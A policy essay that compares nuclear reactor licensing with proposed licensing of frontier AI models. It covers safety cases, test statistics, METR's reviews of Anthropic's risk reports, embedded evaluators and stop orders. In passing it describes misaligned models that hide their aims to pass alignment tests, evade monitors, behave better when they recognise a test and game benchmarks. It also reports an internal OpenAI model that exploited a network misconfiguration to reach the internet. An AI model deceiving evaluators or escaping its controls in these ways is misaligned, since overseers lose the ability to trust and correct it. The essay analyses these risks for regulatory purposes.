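It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role policymakers expect them to play. AI companies also currently set their own thresholds, and Anthropic's August report includes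 revised ones for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

A statute could combine the two triggers. Developers above a compute or spending threshold would have to notify the agency and let it test their models, and the test results would determine which models need a licence. A model should also need a licence if the tests could not rule out a dangerous capability, because otherwise its developer would benefit from weak tests.

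Congress also has to decide when a developer needs the licence. MONITOR's approval before release suits dangers that come from users, such as someone planning a biological attack. But Anthropic says in its report that several kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause catastrophic harm when customers use its models than when its own staff do. A licence required only at release would come too late to address the risk from internal use.

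A licence to train would come first, before the developer had a finished model to test. The two reactor applications suggest a solution. The regulator could base a permit to train on the developer's plans for security, monitoring and stopping the run, and a permit for internal use on tests of the finished model. Public release would then need a check of how the model could be misused. That check should be stricter if the developer wanted to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

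### How much proof is enough

The nuclear industry expresses safety partly in numbers. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the failure rates of parts and barriers. The NRC's benchmark is no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. Across 94 reactors, roughly the American fleet, that is no more than about one such accident a century. The NRC uses the benchmark to help judge designs and proposed changes, but it is not the legal definition of adequate protection.

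Nobody can observe such a low rate at a single plant, so engineers calculate it. Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in 100 years and has two backup systems, each of which fails one time in 10. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

Now suppose that both backups stand in the same basement, where one flood could disable them together. If the second fails half the time once the first has failed, the chance becomes

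1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 5/10,000.

If all 94 reactors had this fault, there would be a core-damage accident about every 21 years. But testing either backup alone could still show one failure in 10, so the engineers would have to look for the shared cause.

AI safety cases are vulnerable to the same mistake. A developer might rely on training to make a model well behaved, and on monitoring to catch it if the training fails. But a model that hides its aims well enough to pass alignment tests may also be good at evading the monitor. Anthropic's report rates the company's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the company has missed pervasive misalignment, so its safety case depends heavily on such misalignment being unlikely.

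AI developers have an advantage over reactor builders because they can run the same model thousands of times. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

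AI tests are rarely independent in this sense, because many prompts are variations on the same scenario. Suppose a tester runs 300 scenarios with 100 variations each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 30,000 trials give only as much information as about 600 independent ones. If the tester saw no failures, they could rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 200.

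The trials may also differ from real use. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic accepts in its report that this could be more common than it believes. METR (2026) had raised the problem in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra adds that training may have taught models to game the published alignment benchmarks. After release, users will search for failures and share what they find, so the failure rate can rise even though the model stays the same.

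A numerical target also needs a sensible unit. If a chatbot held ten million conversations a day and failed in one in 10,000, it would fail 1,000 times a day. A target for catastrophic failures would have to cover all copies of a model over a year. No developer can yet calculate that figure nearly as confidently as reactor engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor accident.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

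METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports give some idea of how a regulator's staff might handle a safety case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's August claims about misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

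METR was estimating how large the risk probably was. A licensing agency would ask whether the company had shown the risk to be low, and on METR's findings it would have had to refuse the licence or send the application back. In May METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict on Anthropic's February report. It agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

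The October reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. METR had much better access for a study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

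A regulator could demand the full evidence and keep trade secrets confidential, as the NRC does with reactor designs. The public would then have to trust the regulator's interpretation of that evidence. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible so that outside scientists can check their judgement. An AI statute could require the agency to do the same, and have someone other than the applicant decide what to redact.

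### Whether nuclear-style proof suits AI

Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a model that people use for almost everything. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists AI's general purpose as one way it differs from nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear comparisons distract from practical rules for each sector. It criticises the idea of an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but its point about sectors also applies to a domestic licence, because a medical regulator knows more about medical errors than an AI commission would.

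A medical regulator would never see a model that a laboratory used only for its own research. A licence could cover a short list of catastrophes, as the definition in the July FRONTIER bill did, and leave ordinary harms to other agencies. The applicant would still have to argue that it had considered every important route to those catastrophes.

Copying is harder to deal with, because the NRC can shut down a reactor, but revoking a developer's licence achieves little once someone has stolen or published the weights. Scharre (2024) argues in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* that governments can control the specialised chips needed to train the most advanced models. Kaplan's disclosure weakens this argument, because developers can now do more with less computing, though Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Before training a model, an applicant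 should therefore have to prove that it can protect the weights.

The remaining objection is that AI has no settled science of how systems fail. Engineers can calculate how hot a reactor's fuel will get because they understand how heat and water behave, but nobody can calculate from a model's weights whether it will deceive its operators. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify. She thinks the field first needs much more evidence, which it could use to develop standards and then enforce them across the industry.

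Nuclear licensing also began before the science was ready, as the dispute over emergency cooling showed. Later experiments suggested that the 1973 cooling rules were cautious enough, but the AEC did not know this when it issued the earlier licences. An AI agency could limit this risk by granting short-term licences for restricted uses and demanding better evidence at each renewal. It would also have to refuse an applicant whose main argument was that nobody had found a problem yet.

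## Inspecting licensees, stopping unsafe work and bearing the cost

A reactor runs for decades, so most of the NRC's work on a plant comes after licensing. AI models go out of date much sooner, but their developers keep training new ones and using them internally. A regulator that only read applications would miss most of this training and internal use.

### Inspectors, colours and orders

The NRC began posting resident inspectors in 1978 and extended this to every plant after Three Mile Island. Each site usually has at least two. They walk through the plant, watch safety tests and read the operator's log of problems. The operator must let them in immediately and may not warn staff that they are coming. The NRC reassigns inspectors after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

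When inspectors find that an operator has made a mistake, the NRC estimates how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage and gives the finding a colour.

| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator fixes the problem under routine inspection |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection that looks for causes across the plant |
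| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A long inspection by a large team, and possibly formal orders |

If a problem can't wait, the NRC can order a reactor to shut down at once. The licensee may demand a hearing, but the reactor normally stays off in the meantime. In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty, although no equipment had failed. The agency rarely has to go that far, because a licensee that knows an order is coming will usually negotiate.

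### Davis-Besse, 2001–02

One such negotiation went badly wrong at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had failed in 1977. In early 2001 workers at a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks around some of the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside could shoot the nozzle out and let cooling water escape. That August the NRC asked operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could wait.

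Davis-Besse was in the most vulnerable group. Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep the reactor running until refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down by 31 December 2001, then dropped the order when the company offered to stop on 16 February.

The NRC's staff had no direct evidence that the nozzles at Davis-Besse were cracked, and they decided, based on a risk calculation, that a few more weeks of operation would be acceptable. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced the decision. He also found that the NRC had in effect demanded absolute proof of a danger before it would close a plant, although the law requires the operator to give reasonable assurance of safety. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the calculation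 had understated the risk, and even the understated figure was higher than the NRC normally accepted.

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found that leaking water containing boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the vessel head. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was still holding in a pressure of around 150 atmospheres. Its designers had intended the lining only to resist corrosion. The NRC had been worried about cracks and had not suspected a hole, but an order based on the cracks would have uncovered the hole weeks earlier.

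Resident inspectors were at the plant while the corrosion spread, probably for years. They knew of some signs, such as acid deposits and rust that kept clogging equipment, but did not connect them. The NRC considered Davis-Besse well run and had paid it less attention. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about how thoroughly it had cleaned and inspected the vessel head.

The reactor stayed shut for two years, and the NRC issued a red finding. It fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest fine up to then, and the company paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two former employees of helping to deceive the NRC. Repairs and replacement electricity cost the company roughly $600 million, about a hundred times the NRC's fine, so a long closure is probably a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

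### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed the call and listed conditions for doing so. No AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make the evaluator's pay depend on its findings. Evaluators should have the final say over their reports and disclose how much access they had. Each company should admit several evaluator organisations and encourage them to say where they disagree.

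A company that accepts these terms voluntarily can also withdraw from them. Two days before the forum's letter came out, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory and let the government set binding standards. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Of the three December bills, the SAFE draft comes closest to what the coalition requested.

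The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to examine training, internal safeguards and serious incidents as well as the models themselves. One incident at OpenAI shows why. According to Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration in September and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. An evaluator who saw only the test results of finished models would have learned nothing about the network. Evaluators would need at least:

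- a list of the models in training or internal use, and what each has permission to do
- the logs of what those models did, including when they worked without supervision
- all test results, including those the company left out of its reports
- versions of the models without their safeguards, to measure what a thief or a misaligned model could do
- private conversations with staff, who often know about a problem before it appears in a report.

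Laboratories can provide this kind of access. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, notes approvingly that Anthropic has given METR researchers access much like an employee's. But inspectors at Davis-Besse had full access, and they saw the warning signs and missed their meaning. AI evaluators may find warning signs even harder to interpret, because nobody has decades of experience with how AI systems go wrong. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Evaluators also depend on the company's records, so an AI statute should make falsifying them a crime.

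An AI regulator could not assign colours to findings the way the NRC does, because nobody can calculate how much a given lapse adds to the chance of a catastrophe. It could instead grade an incident by what was left to prevent harm. If a model got past one safeguard and the next one stopped it, the finding might be white. If it got past all of them and did no damage only because it wasn't capable enough, the finding should be red, because the next model might be capable enough to cause harm.

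### When to stop a developer, and what to stop

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the July FRONTIER bill called catastrophic (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

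Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. According to a framework ARI (2026) published in August, the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. Anthropic has some reason to want a narrower power, because a president could misuse a vague one. The draft's list of harms seems a reasonable way to narrow it. The draft's use of the word "imminent" is more troubling, because it could lead officials to wait for the kind of proof the NRC wanted at Davis-Besse. Congress could keep the list but let the regulator stop work whenever a developer can't show that its safeguards against those harms are working.

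A statute would also have to say what the order covers. A House bill unveiled in July after an OpenAI model carried out a hack would let the government either shut down or restrict risky models, as reported by Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The choice matters because some activities are much easier to stop than others:

- **Training.** A developer can pause a training run and save the unfinished model, so a short stop mostly wastes computing time. The order should also cover the saved copy, or the developer could resume the run elsewhere.
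- **Internal use.** This is harder, because the model may be writing the company's software and monitoring other models. Reactor fuel still needs cooling after a shutdown, and a laboratory might likewise have to keep some systems running while it replaced the model. The order should cancel the model's passwords and permissions, and cover any new models trained on its output.
- **Public release.** A developer can quickly cut off customers who use a model on its servers. Some may depend on it for important work, so the regulator might first disable only the dangerous functions.
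- **Copied weights.** The government can forbid further publication and tell American cloud companies to stop running the model, but it can't reach copies on private computers or abroad.

Fines would back up these orders. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes penalties in the July bill of up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $365 million. That would hurt a small developer, but one of the largest might pay it to stay ahead, so the regulator would still need the power to stop the work. The bill would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use as well as from released models.

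### Whether the NRC stopped nuclear power

Critics such as Reason fear that a regulator with these powers would do to AI what they believe the NRC did to nuclear power.

Getting a reactor approved is slow and expensive. The NRC charges applicants roughly $300 for each hour its staff spend on a review, and operators also pay about $5 million a year for each reactor. Preparing an application can cost far more than the fees. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent over $500 million getting its first design ready for review. NRC staff then took three and a half years to review it, and the NRC issued the final certification in January 2023, six years after the company applied. Two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got their licences in 2012, after a review of about four years.

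The NRC also changed its requirements while companies were building reactors. After Three Mile Island, some had to redo finished work while paying interest on billions of dollars in loans. However, utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed.

More recent projects suggest that licensing was often not the main obstacle. Vogtle's owners finished construction in 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. The owners of two South Carolina reactors got licences in 2012 and abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. By 2018 the NRC had licensed new reactors at six other sites, but the companies cancelled or shelved every one, mostly because natural gas was cheap and construction looked too risky. NuScale's first customers cancelled their planned plant in 2023 after its expected cost rose and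 too few utilities signed up.

A critic could reply that safety rules had made these reactors too expensive before anyone applied for a licence. Eash-Gates and colleagues tested part of this argument in a 2020 paper in Joule and found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of the increase. Some of the indirect costs may also have come from regulation, so the study doesn't show that the NRC was blameless, but it makes it hard to believe that the agency stopped nuclear power on its own.

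The NRC can also move faster. In 2026 it gave TerraPower a permit to build an unusual sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, about two years after the company applied. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to run it.

### Reviewing models that change every few months

A two-year review is quick for a reactor but would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025. If a developer finished a new model every three months and each review took 18 months, the limit Trump set for new reactors, the developer would have six newer models ready by the time the first was approved. Even METR took about two months to publish its review of Anthropic's August risk report.

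The regulator could save time by evaluating a model during training. Its evaluators would then already know the model's safeguards and failures, and would need to run only the final tests before release. The regulator could also copy a rule for changes to existing reactors. An operator may make a change without prior approval if it meets several conditions, including a written analysis showing that the change would increase the likelihood and severity of accidents no more than minimally. Inspectors can check the analysis later. An AI developer could release small updates in the same way, but would need approval for an update that gave the model new tools or markedly improved its results on dangerous tasks.

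Developers would be tempted to call every update small, and a series of small updates could add up to a large change. The regulator should therefore compare each update with the last version it approved.

### Large firms and scarce experts

Another objection is that licensing would protect the companies that are already ahead. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Blumenthal worried that a few big companies would control AI, and Marcus warned of regulatory capture. NuScale's application cost $500 million. The July FRONTIER bill's threshold is $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, so a similar application would cost a company just above the threshold about half of what it spent on development in that time.

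Small companies below the threshold would pay nothing, which answers part of the objection, at least until Congress has to lower the threshold. The government could provide shared testing equipment and charge new applicants less, as Congress told the NRC in 2024 to do for advanced reactors. It should also let applicants reuse evidence from earlier approvals. None of this would stop the largest companies from lobbying the agency, which would still get most of its expertise from the few companies it licensed.

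Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier AI. The number needed may be fairly small, though. If a regulator placed 15 evaluators in each of six companies, it would need 90, plus specialists at headquarters. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from leading laboratories by paying far more than the usual civil service salary, and Congress already lets American financial regulators set their own pay. An AI regulator would need similar freedom. It should also ban evaluators from owning shares in AI companies and make them wait before taking a job with a company they had inspected.

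Funding the agency through licence fees would help but might not protect its budget from cuts. In an opinion piece for Fierce Network, the communications analyst Stephen Saunders notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8 per cent and eliminating nearly 200 jobs, even though fees cover more than 80 per cent of the agency's costs. Congress could let an AI regulator spend its fees without yearly approval, as some bank regulators do. That would make it harder for companies to weaken the agency through the annual budget, but also harder for Congress to correct it.

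### An industry-run regulator

The companies already have the experts, so some people want them to run the regulator under government supervision. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for them and can fine them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that, under his plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later required to release a model in the United States. Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar plan. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026)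 reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body by September.

This would probably be faster than setting up a new federal agency, and 30 days would fit the pace of AI releases. But an industry that pays for its own tests may get the results it wants. Both Lorica and the Council on Foreign Relations cite the credit-rating agencies, which took money from sellers of mortgage investments and gave high grades to bad ones before the 2008 financial crisis. The council recommends that no AI company money fund the process of defining what counts as safe, though companies could pay for shared testing tools. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

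The nuclear industry has also regulated itself for decades through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other plants visit each site about every two years, and INPO grades the plant and tells its chief executive the result. The public doesn't see the grades, but the industry's insurer takes them into account when setting premiums. INPO can also embarrass a plant's managers in front of their peers. After the NRC closed Peach Bottom, INPO told the owner's board that the company's top management was also to blame, and the chief executive soon left.

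INPO works partly because the NRC exists. The political scientist Joseph Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that operators cooperated both because an accident at one plant would hurt them all and because they feared the government regulator. AI companies may also fear that one disaster would bring strict rules for everyone. But most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and lost nothing by sharing what they knew, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and could lose a lead by sharing their methods. INPO did not catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse either.

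An industry body might also lack the legal power to stop a member quickly. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private organisation probably can't exercise that much government power unsupervised. An AI standards body could still run tests and share lessons from accidents, as INPO does. But only the government could order a developer to halt a training run or withdraw a model, and it would need enough experts of its own to know when to do so.
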